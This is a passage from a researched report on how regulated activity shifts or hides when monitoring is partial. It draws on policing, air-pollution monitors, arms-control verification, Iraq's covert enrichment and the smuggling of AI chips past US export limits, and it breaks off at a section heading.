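Importers, companies and account holders often shifted their activity when a rule covered only part of it. By contrast, studies of street crime mostly find that when police concentrate on a few places, crime there usually falls and seldom moves nearby. Robbery is illegal on every street and drunk driving on every road, but police watch only some of them, so an offender who wants to continue needs an unwatched place or hour.

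### Police patrols at hot spots

Many evaluators have looked for a rise in crime in the streets near patrolled hot spots, which should occur if patrols only pushed offenders away, and on the whole they have not found one. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006) studied this question in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, at places where drug and prostitution offences were concentrated.

The Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) summarises a review of 65 studies, 27 of them randomised trials. The studies contained 78 tests of hot spots policing, and 62 reported noteworthy falls in crime or disorder. The average effect was smaller in the randomised trials but still statistically significant. The benefits were more likely to spread to areas next to the hot spots than crime was to move there.

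According to Braga and Weisburd (2020), few researchers now doubt that hot spots policing reduces crime, but the size of the effect raises questions for policy. The review described the average effect as "small" using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between patrolled and unpatrolled places by the usual variation among places. A small effect also makes displacement hard to find, as Weisburd and Green warned about the Minneapolis patrols.

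Still, evaluators keep finding that nearby streets improve, which we would not expect if displacement were usually total. One plausible reason offenders don't move is that the next corner is a poor substitute. A drug dealer who moves three streets away has to tell his customers and may run into a rival. Offenders may also not know where the extra patrols end, and so behave more cautiously over a wider area than the police are watching.

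### Changes of place and other changes

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a breakdown from a 2009 review by Guerette and Bowers. They examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, meaning measures such as locks and lighting that make a particular crime harder or riskier. Most evaluations allowed several checks for displacement, each for one thing offenders might change.

| What offenders might change | Number of checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion of benefits |
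|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% in the bottom row is the share of checks in which reviewers saw evidence consistent with some displacement, however little, not the share of activity that was displaced. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the numbers as a general guide. When displacement occurred, it was on average smaller than the gain from the measure.

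Displacement and diffusion look equally common only because of the checks for a change of place. In the other four rows combined, evaluators found signs of displacement in 84 of 300 checks (28%) and of diffusion in 52 (17%). They looked for a change of place in nearly half of all checks, but for a change of time or method in only 14%. Changes of time and method are among those one would expect from a night curfew on flights. The 36% displacement rate for time may be too high, though, because it is based on 31 checks and evaluators may have looked mainly where they already suspected a shift.

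### Why scale matters

Most hot spots are small, so offenders don't have to go far to leave one. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 studies of measures covering larger areas and found that displacement was not common there either. None of those studies was fully randomised, and only 20 had results the reviewers could combine statistically.

Displaced crime that scatters widely is hard to detect, even when an evaluation covers a larger area. Suppose extra patrols remove one burglary a year from each of 100 streets, and half of those burglaries move to the 2,000 surrounding streets. Each surrounding street then has only one extra burglary every 40 years. If those streets normally have one burglary a year each, their yearly total rises from 2,000 to 2,050. Chance alone would typically change that total by about 45, so an evaluator could easily miss the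 increase.

Suppose the police do the same on 1,000 streets surrounded by 20,000 others. The surrounding total rises by 500, while chance would typically move it by about 141. Displacement on each street is no greater than before, but an evaluator can now detect it. A small trial may therefore find no displacement even when there is quite a lot of it.

Measured displacement can also depend on which crimes are counted. In an experiment with Blattman and co-authors, Bogotá's police increased patrols on randomly chosen streets. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2017 version of the study found suggestive evidence of property crime moving away from those streets, but little displacement of violent crime.

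Theft is more likely than violence to move when police patrol only certain streets. A thief wants money and can find it on many streets. A fight outside a bar starts because of who happens to be there, and if a patrol prevents it, the same people are unlikely to arrange another fight across town. Combining the two kinds of crime in one average would hide the movement of thieves. Smugglers and tax evaders resemble thieves in this respect, so average results for street crime probably understate how readily they would move.

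### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

Banerjee and colleagues tested displacement more directly, working with the police in Rajasthan, India. Before the experiment, drivers there had almost no reason to fear a breath test. Surveyors visited police stations in the comparison group on 925 nights and saw a checkpoint on seven of them.

The experiment covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Each station's chief first ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. The researchers randomly chose some stations to hold every checkpoint at the best place, and others to rotate among all three on random days. A third group held no extra checkpoints. Stations in the first two groups ran one, two or three checkpoints a week, from 7 p.m. to 10 p.m., for one to three months. Rotating stations held no more checkpoints than fixed ones on the same schedule, so each of their three places got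 about a third as many as a fixed station's single place.

Across all the stations with checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by 17% and night-time deaths by 25% during the crackdown and the following 90 days. Most of this came from the rotating checkpoints, where accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%. The fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either. The difference between the two methods was statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths, which are rarer. The paper's abstract gives the 17% and 25% as the effect of rotating checkpoints alone, but its main text gives them as the average for both methods.

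The accident figures cover each station's whole area, including roads without checkpoints. If drunk drivers had only changed roads, the total would have stayed about the same. The fall in accidents at rotating stations is therefore evidence that some people stopped driving drunk at night, or drove drunk less often at night.

At fixed checkpoints, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night as the checkpoints became more frequent, but accidents in those areas did not fall significantly. This suggests that many of the drivers switched to other roads, so the drop in arrests could have been mistaken for a drop in drunk driving. At rotating checkpoints, arrests per night held steady while accidents fell.

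However, drivers did not simply move to the next-best road. In the week after the crackdown, the researchers asked every station to hold one checkpoint on its second-ranked road. The rotating stations caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than the comparison stations did. The fixed stations caught 32% fewer, even though they had never checked that road before. This diffusion of benefits lasted about 39 days. The finding is somewhat uncertain because only 109 stations held the final checkpoint, although the researchers found no sign that compliance differed between the groups.

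Sober drivers also avoided the checkpoints. Traffic on the watched roads fell by more than the loss of drunk drivers could account for, since they made up only 2% to 3% of it. Some of the sober drivers may have been unlicensed or wanted to avoid delays. Watching a road can therefore also displace people who aren't doing what the police are looking for.

Some drivers may have travelled earlier instead. Daytime accidents rose at the rotating stations during the crackdown, but the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. There was no sign of spillover into the areas of neighbouring police stations, and most stations are far apart.

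### How drivers found the unwatched road

The driver in this experiment has to find out where the police are, whereas the smugglers in the earlier model already knew the risk on each route. Banerjee and colleagues treat him like a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds, which economists call a multi-armed bandit problem. Each night he can drive drunk on one of three roads or stay home. If he stays home, he avoids the police but learns nothing about where they are.

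Once he has met a checkpoint and knows that a crackdown has begun, he revises his estimate for a road each time he uses it:

estimated chance of a checkpoint = (a + checkpoints seen) / (a + b + nights driven)

Here a and b describe what he believed at the start. His first estimate is a / (a + b), and he gives it as much weight as a + b nights of experience.

The researchers chose the values that best fitted the arrests and accidents. For the second-ranked road, drivers began with an estimated 11.9% chance of police being there, which carried as much weight as about eight nights of experience. One trip without seeing police would lower the estimate only to 10.6%, and five such trips to 7.3%. For the third-ranked road, they began at 6.2%, but this estimate carried so little weight that a single trip without seeing police would cut it nearly to zero.

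This could explain why fixed checkpoints emptied the second road without reducing accidents much. Drivers who met police on the first road assumed the second was risky too and avoided it. They were more willing to try the third road, found no police there and used it again. In the fitted model, drunk driving on the third road falls at the start of a fixed crackdown and then quickly recovers.

The conclusions about the third road are less certain than the results from the second. Fixed stations had no planned checkpoints on the third road, so the researchers inferred how many drunk drivers used it. The estimate of how quickly drivers learned about that road is also imprecise. And the fitted model predicts a significant fall in accidents at fixed stations, which the data did not show.

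Banerjee and colleagues then used the model to work out how best to allocate 20 checkpoints over 120 days. The best plan spread them over 100 days, with eight on the first road and twelve divided between the other two. The model predicts that this would cut drunk driving by 67%. Dividing the checkpoints among the roads works partly because drivers like the three roads almost equally. In the model, 26% of potential drunk drivers use the first road before the crackdown, 25% use the second and 21% use the third, so concentrating on the first would leave two good substitutes.

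If drivers had begun with accurate beliefs about how long and how intensively police would check, the best campaign would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of checkpoints on the preferred road, mainly to make it obvious that the crackdown had started. So rotating checkpoints is not always better. It worked in Rajasthan because drivers had other roads they liked nearly as well and quickly learned which were unwatched.

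Offenders can also learn to hide their activity without moving it. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Mobarak and a co-author, in which fish vendors in Chile learned to disguise illegal sales from regulators, particularly when enforcement was intense.

### Air monitors that ran one day in six

Unlike drivers in Rajasthan, who had to work out where the police would be, American polluters could look up when the government would measure the air. Each year the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a calendar of the days when part-time monitors will sample particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust. Many of these monitors run every sixth day. In 1993 the agency estimated that a monitor on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for one that ran daily.

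Regulators use the readings to determine whether a county meets national air standards. If it doesn't, its factories face stricter rules and the area can lose federal approval for highway projects. Local officials therefore have a reason to want clean air on sampling days in particular.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a NASA satellite to measure pollution on the other five days. The satellite passed over each area at about 10.30 every morning, whether or not the monitor was running, and measured how much the particles in the air dimmed the sunlight. From 2001 to 2013, pollution around 1,193 part-time monitoring sites was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones.

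The gap between monitored and unmonitored days is about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. It is hard to explain without the monitoring schedule, because weather and traffic do not follow a six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around sites that monitored every day. There was also none around more than 800 sites that mostly sampled toxic pollutants on the same six-day schedule, but whose readings were not subject to any regulatory standard. When a part-time monitor closed, the gap around it disappeared.

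The gap was largest when a county was most at risk of exceeding the annual limit for fine particles, which was then 15 micrograms per cubic metre. It exceeded 7% if the previous month's level had been above that limit. There was no detectable gap when pollution was far below the limit.

Polluters could have produced this pattern by moving polluting work from monitored days to unmonitored ones, which would be displacement in time, or by cutting pollution on monitored days without making up for it later. To tell which they did, Zou looked at pollution after monitors closed. It rose on the days when the monitor would have run and changed little on the others. Zou concludes that polluters were cutting pollution for a day at a time rather than shifting it to other days.

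The evidence against displacement is weaker than it sounds, because a shift to other days could easily have gone unnoticed. If polluters had moved all of the missing pollution to the other five days, each of those days would have been only about 0.3% dirtier. Even Zou's estimate of a 0.87% change in average pollution after a monitor closed was not statistically significant.

Even if the displacement share was zero, the monitors understated average pollution. Suppose pollution is 100 on the monitored day and 101.6 on each of the other five days. The true average is 101.3, but the monitor records 100. If the gap is 7% instead, the true average is 105.8. A county close to the limit could therefore pass even though it would fail if its air were measured every day.

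Zou also found that local governments may have contributed to the gap. Many issue "Action Day" warnings when they expect bad air, asking people to drive less and save energy. Across 6,232 warnings, officials were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day than on an unmonitored one. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of these warnings, which is too few to explain the whole gap but is direct evidence that officials responded to the schedule. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so may find it easier to cut output for a day.

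Polluters do shift their emissions in some other settings. Zou cites research by Vollaard and by Agarwal and co-authors that found emissions increase after sunset, when they are presumably harder to see.

More frequent sampling reduced the problem. Around monitors that ran every third day, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found a response at those far from any daily monitor. Daily sampling at the roughly 600 sites that ran every sixth day would have cost about $12 million more a year. A secret random schedule might have achieved much of the same benefit without taking more samples. The EPA chose a fixed cycle partly because random sampling would have been harder to administer.

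### Boats that do not broadcast

Many larger fishing boats must carry a transmitter that broadcasts their position, so officials can see whether they enter protected waters. If the broadcasts from a protected area stop, the boats may have left, or their captains may have switched off the transmitters and kept fishing. Satellite images can help officials tell which happened.

A boat that appears in a satellite image without a matching broadcast may not be required to carry a transmitter. Suppose a satellite detects 100 fishing boats and only 30 match a broadcast. If 60 of the other 70 are too small to need a transmitter or come from countries that don't require one, at most 10 have switched theirs off. Counting all 70 as evaders would make evasion look at least seven times as common as it is.

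Most of the 60 boats that don't have to broadcast would have been fishing unseen even without the rule. They count as displacement only if the rule changed what their owners did, for example if an owner bought a smaller boat or registered in another country to avoid the requirement. To show that, a researcher would need to know how many such boats were fishing before the rule began.

A broadcast track that ends in the middle of the ocean and resumes days later is better evidence that a captain switched off the transmitter. It still isn't proof, since receivers can miss signals in crowded waters or when few satellites are overhead. A captain may also switch off the transmitter for reasons other than illegal fishing, such as keeping a good fishing ground secret from competitors or avoiding pirates. These innocent explanations become less likely when gaps cluster along the edge of a protected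 area and images show boats inside it during those gaps.

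## Have states moved weapons work to where treaties could not check it?

Governments mostly monitor each other's weapons from a distance, with few chances to inspect them up close. Negotiators therefore tend to set limits on things that satellites and other remote sensors can count. The 1972 SALT agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union capped missile launchers, because silos and submarines show up in satellite photographs. It did not cap warheads, which satellites cannot count once they are inside a missile. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and their warhead totals rose by thousands. The agreement cannot explain all of that rise, because the United States had started deploying missiles with several warheads in 1970.

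The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), written for the US Congress, distinguishes objects at known locations, such as a production plant, from elusive ones, such as a mobile missile. A treaty that covers only objects at known locations gives a government that wants to cheat a reason to invest in elusive ones.

### What the 1963 test ban left out

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll with about twice the expected force. Its fallout killed one man on a Japanese fishing boat and made others seriously ill. Public alarm about fallout led to eight years of talks on a test ban. *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history from the U.S. Department of State, calls verification the most persistent obstacle.

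In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out what monitors could detect. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how they had little trouble with explosions in the air and the sea. An explosion in the atmosphere gives off sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, and one in the ocean sends sound a long way through the water. But a deep underground explosion can be detected only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes produce too.

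The experts accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in all directions, so every station should first record an upward movement, whereas in an earthquake some stations first record a downward one. The experts recommended a network of about 170 land stations, which they expected to identify 90% of events equal in strength to a 5-kiloton explosion.

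New American tests soon made the US government more pessimistic. It now thought the network would achieve 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the real number was about zero.

The physicist Albert Latter raised another worry when he calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. An official panel thought the cavity would make the bomb look only about ten times smaller. Hiding a test this way also proved difficult in practice. In 1962 the United States planned a cavity for a test of just 100 tons, at a cost of $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity.

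Inspectors would have had to visit the site to settle doubtful cases. The Soviet Union refused to allow more than three inspections a year, while the United States gradually lowered its demand from 20 to seven. By 1962 American scientists expected 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union that were large enough to worry them. If there were 12 and inspectors chose among them at random, they would have a 25% chance of visiting the site of a given secret test with three inspections and a 58% chance with seven.

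In July 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Negotiators then turned to a test ban covering only the atmosphere, outer space and the sea, and finished it within ten days. The ban's scope did not exactly match what could be detected, since an American panel had warned the year before that tests in space would be hard to detect.

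The treaty also bans peaceful nuclear explosions in those three places, because monitors would have struggled to tell them from weapons tests. Keeping lawful pilots on the ground at night follows the same reasoning. Another clause forbids any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. Richards and Zavales explain that this clause was meant to stop a government from heaping a little earth over a surface explosion and calling it an underground test.

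### Test counts before and after

Fedchenko, in *Nuclear explosions, 1945–2016*, gives yearly counts by country and environment. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.

| Year | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
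| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |

The displacement share depends heavily on the baseline. Between 1957–62 and 1964–69, the average number of American atmospheric tests per year fell by 21 and the average number of underground tests rose by 31, a share of 147%. The Soviet atmospheric average fell by 31 and the underground average rose by 15, a share of 49%. But comparing 1964 with 1962 alone gives a Soviet share of only 10% and no American displacement, since US underground tests fell from 57 to 45. Neither baseline is good, because the longer one includes a moratorium of almost three years and 1962 had more tests than any other year on record.

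The United States had started to move underground before the treaty, partly because of fallout. In 1956 its testers sometimes waited up to three weeks for a safe wind, which encouraged them to develop underground methods. When the moratorium collapsed in September 1961, the United States resumed testing underground and did not test in the atmosphere until the following April. The treaty is a more likely cause of the Soviet shift, since the Soviet Union carried out two underground tests before it and 494 after.

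### Displacement or a bargain?

The Soviet shift looks like displacement in the sense used here, but neither side was deceiving the other. Both governments knew by 1963 that a partial ban would still allow underground tests. Khrushchev had rejected President Eisenhower's 1959 proposal for a partial ban, complaining that the United States would carry on testing underground and in space. The Soviet Union turned down a similar draft in 1962 because it permitted underground tests.

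President Kennedy's *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) said that the treaty "prohibits only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police," which left underground testing legal. American military chiefs made an extensive underground programme a condition of their support. To help win ratification, Kennedy promised in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963) that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward."

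Some underground tests after 1963 breached that year's test ban treaty by leaking radioactive gas and particles across borders. According to the National Security Archive (2013), the United States and the Soviet Union avoided publicly criticizing each other for these breaches.

Whether the treaty worked depends on which harm it was meant to reduce. Underground tests released far less fallout than atmospheric ones, so moving every test underground was still a large improvement, though France and China never signed and set off another 69 bombs in the atmosphere. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week. Kennedy had argued that developing weapons underground was slower and more expensive. That may have discouraged poorer countries, but it did not stop the superpowers.

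Negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty largely because they underestimated seismology. Monitoring then improved, because the test-ban dispute persuaded the US government to spend far more on seismology and the tests themselves gave scientists better data. According to Richards and Zavales, by the late 1960s monitors had reached the standard that the United States wanted in 1963. Yet states did not agree on a treaty banning tests everywhere until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

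### Iraq's undeclared enrichment

Unlike the Soviet Union, which tested underground openly, Iraq hid an entire industry. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked that the declared material was still where it should be. A government could pass those checks while processing undeclared uranium in an undeclared plant, as long as its declared material stayed in place.

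After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the ceasefire required it to accept much broader inspections. IAEA documents reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists show that in April Iraq listed only the nuclear material it had already declared. It left out its plants for electromagnetic enrichment, which uses magnets to separate out the uranium useful in bombs. During the second inspection, Iraqis moved equipment after the chief inspector had ordered them to leave everything in place. Photographs strongly suggested that the equipment was for enrichment, and the IAEA team concluded that Iraq had an undeclared programme.

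Davis and Kay estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that the program had cost $5–10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. They also estimate that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

Some of this work took place very close to the inspectors. Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, was Iraq's main declared nuclear research centre. According to *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, buildings there also housed research on two enrichment methods. Whether work escaped monitoring therefore depended partly on which buildings inspectors could enter.

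When Iraq was short of time, it also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel, aiming to finish the first part by April 1991. The IAEA later called this a "blatant and readily detectable" violation. Using the declared fuel would have taken months and risked early exposure, while the hidden programme took a decade and cost billions. A government that wants a bomb badly enough may still choose the hidden programme, just as the smugglers with the most to gain switched to the expensive river route.

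It is harder to show that safeguards caused the secrecy. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, so Iraq had good reason to hide its facilities from bombers as well as inspectors. Estimating the share of weapons work that moved rather than stopped would also require knowing how many governments gave up on a bomb because of safeguards, and those governments rarely say so.

The IAEA's main response was the Additional Protocol, whose model text its board approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, enrichment research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take samples from surfaces, where tiny particles can reveal past enrichment. In 2003 the IAEA's board urged Iran to adopt a protocol. According to a report reproduced by the Acronym Institute, this would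 help the agency give assurance that Iran had no undeclared material or activities.

The protocol makes some of the closest substitutes visible, as a treaty with every tax haven would. Inspectors still cannot search a whole country, so they need some idea of where to look. Proposed treaties on AI training would have the same problem. A government can also decline to sign the protocol.

### Exercises just below the threshold

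Under the Vienna Document, a set of rules agreed by European and North American states and last revised in 2011, a government must give 42 days' notice of a military exercise with at least 9,000 troops. It must invite foreign observers if at least 13,000 troops take part. Separate thresholds apply to tanks, other armoured vehicles and artillery.

The troop thresholds apply to each exercise under a single operational command. A government could therefore hold four exercises of 12,000 troops at the same time, each under its own commander, and have 48,000 troops in the field without having to invite observers, provided it also stays below the equipment thresholds. This is structuring, like splitting a large import into small shipments.

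Exercises held without warning the troops in advance are exempt from the 42 days' notice, because an alert announced six weeks ahead would not test how quickly they can react. The government has to give notice only when the exercise starts, and has to admit observers only if it lasts more than 72 hours. But the exemption also covers the sudden troop movements that neighbours most want to know about. In February 2014 Russia announced a surprise exercise with about 150,000 troops while its forces were taking control of Crimea.

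Russia and Belarus said that their Zapad exercise in 2017 would involve about 12,700 troops, 300 below the 13,000 threshold for observers. Germany's defence minister put the number at more than 100,000. The disagreement was partly about whether to count other exercises that Russia was holding at around the same time. A total just under the threshold is suspicious, but it does not prove that Russia split up the exercise to avoid observers. Evidence of displacement would have to come from many exercises, such as a cluster of declared sizes just below 13,000.

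### Mobile missiles and factory gates

Treaties limited mobile missiles with considerable success, even though such missiles seem ideal for cheating because their launchers can hide in forests. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START, signed in 1991, limited mobile intercontinental missiles.

START required road-mobile launchers to be based in restricted areas of no more than five square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. Launchers could leave only under agreed rules, for exercises and certain other purposes. As with the missiles' serial numbers, one launcher in the wrong place could reveal a breach without a full count. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union also had to display launchers for its SS-25 missile, opening the sliding roofs of their garages so that satellites could see inside.

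Inspectors also worked continuously outside the gates of a missile factory in each country. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made the SS-25, which the INF Treaty allowed. The SS-25's first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20, so an SS-20 might have left the factory in a container meant for an SS-25. Inspectors could measure large containers and examine some of the contents.

Counting missiles at the factory gate gives inspectors a firm production total, which investigators of the cocaine trade never had. Suppose 40 missiles leave the factory in a year and 10 are used in test flights. The other 30 should appear at declared bases or storage sites, so if only 25 do, five are missing.

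A hidden force would therefore have needed a second factory, or missiles made before the inspectors arrived, as well as secret bases, crews and maintenance. Soldiers would also have wanted to test the missiles, and other countries can detect test flights. Evading one check would have helped little unless the government evaded the others too. A hidden uranium plant, by contrast, can supply a bomb without sending anything through a declared site.

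The benefit of cheating was also small. START allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, so a few dozen hidden missiles would have added little, whereas a first bomb changes a great deal for a country that has none. This difference in motive may explain the lack of a known hidden force as much as the inspections do, so that lack does not prove that the counting rules deterred cheating.

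Two disputes over compliance with the INF Treaty involved missiles that its inspectors could not count. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty banned for the superpowers. The Soviet Union had supplied them without listing them in the treaty data. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing and later deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

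### Checking without inspectors

Much of this inspection system has since disappeared. Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, as Patton and Podvig note in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. Russia and the United States both promised to stay within the treaty's limits, but they stopped inspections and data exchanges, which made the promises hard to check.

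Patton and Podvig argue that inspections are only one part of verification, alongside intelligence and whatever else governments know about a country. In 1991 and 1992 the United States and Russia each pledged to remove nuclear weapons from their surface ships, without agreeing on any checks. Outsiders can be confident that the United States removed them because its military planning and purchasing are fairly open, but they are less sure about Russia.

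They propose that a government prove its own compliance in public. In one example, a country with 300 missile silos promises to load no more than 100. It publishes a list of all the silos and an encrypted list of 200 empty ones, which it cannot later change without being caught. Every six months a public source of random numbers, such as a lottery, picks a silo from the encrypted list. The government then opens it for commercial satellites to photograph.

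Suppose the country secretly loads 150 silos and fills the gaps in its list with 50 loaded ones. Each draw then has a 25% chance of picking a loaded silo. After five years and ten draws, the chance that none has picked a loaded silo is about 6% (0.75¹⁰).

That calculation assumes that the government cannot empty a selected silo between the draw and the inspection. Patton and Podvig think that drawing one day before the inspection would be late enough. But they estimate that removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more, so a fast crew might finish within the day, and a later draw would be safer.

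The draw also covers only the silos on the list, so a government could open an empty silo every six months for ten years while keeping extra missiles on lorries. Patton and Podvig think the method could be adapted to mobile launchers, but expect that to be more complicated.

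## Have export limits on AI chips moved computing out of sight?

The United States has restricted sales of leading AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies have responded by buying smuggled chips, renting computing in foreign data centres and turning to Chinese chipmakers. Smuggled chips are hard to count because Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, knows how many it sells but not always where they end up. Much of the rented computing is in large, well-known buildings in South-East Asia, so it has moved abroad but is still visible.

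In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity, and very few companies can make such chips. But they describe Chinese buyers getting around the export limits by smuggling chips, using types that the rules don't cover, or renting computing power over the internet. They warn that in the longer run the limits strengthen China's incentive to build a chip supply chain without American involvement, which would make it harder to govern AI through chips.

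### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, based its October 2022 limits on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 analysis, estimates that Chinese buyers bought about 237,000 of them in a year.

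BIS restricted those chips too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200 chip. Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government required a licence for them in April 2025. The US lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

Nvidia kept its chips just inside the export limits, as the Philippine importers had kept their shipments under $5,000. But Nvidia's sales were lawful and appeared in its accounts, so these chips stayed in the monitored channel.

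In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the US government would refuse sales of some stronger chips, including the H200, to China. The government now reviews these sales case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller's shipments of a product to China cannot exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use.

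The most recent major change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give more than a set amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is based in the United States. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

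### Which parts make chips visible?

Most of these rules are meant to deny China computing power, but a licence requirement can also give the government information, because applicants have to say what they want and where it will go. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision, but the government still learned from them how much computing the companies wanted and where.

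Some provisions are mainly meant to let regulators see how chips are made and used. In October 2022 BIS announced that if a foreign government prevented it from checking how a company was using American goods, it would automatically consider blacklisting the company. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) summarises the policy. In January 2025 BIS added checks for the factories that make and package chips, because a Chinese company can also design a chip and have it made abroad.

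The November 2026 rule goes further and makes chip sellers find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre cannot or will not say who owns the companies it serves, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. As with the night curfew on flights, a data centre that refuses to answer will stand out if ordinary ones routinely do.

The limit is equivalent to about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS adds up the computing across linked data centres, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting computing between them. But the limit does not apply to data centres inside the United States or to computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed.

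### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2023 that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China if they tried. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the export controls significantly. Its central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% range from about 20,000 to 800,000.

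*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, uses two methods to estimate the total through 2025. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

One method, which follows CNAS, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can find them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported more than 70 distributors and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. But Epoch estimates that a typical seller sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, so knowing the number of sellers does little to narrow the estimate. The method's central estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

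Epoch's other method begins with the quantities in indictments and news investigations, then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never arrived and undetected smuggling. The last adjustment matters most. If investigators knew of 150,000 H100-equivalents that really reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, but 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch's central guess is 25%, partly because that is an estimated detection rate for tax evasion. Nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling. This method gives an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

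Combining the two methods, Epoch estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The methods roughly agree, but this is only mildly reassuring, because their ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway, and both methods use some of the same cases.

### What have prosecutors alleged?

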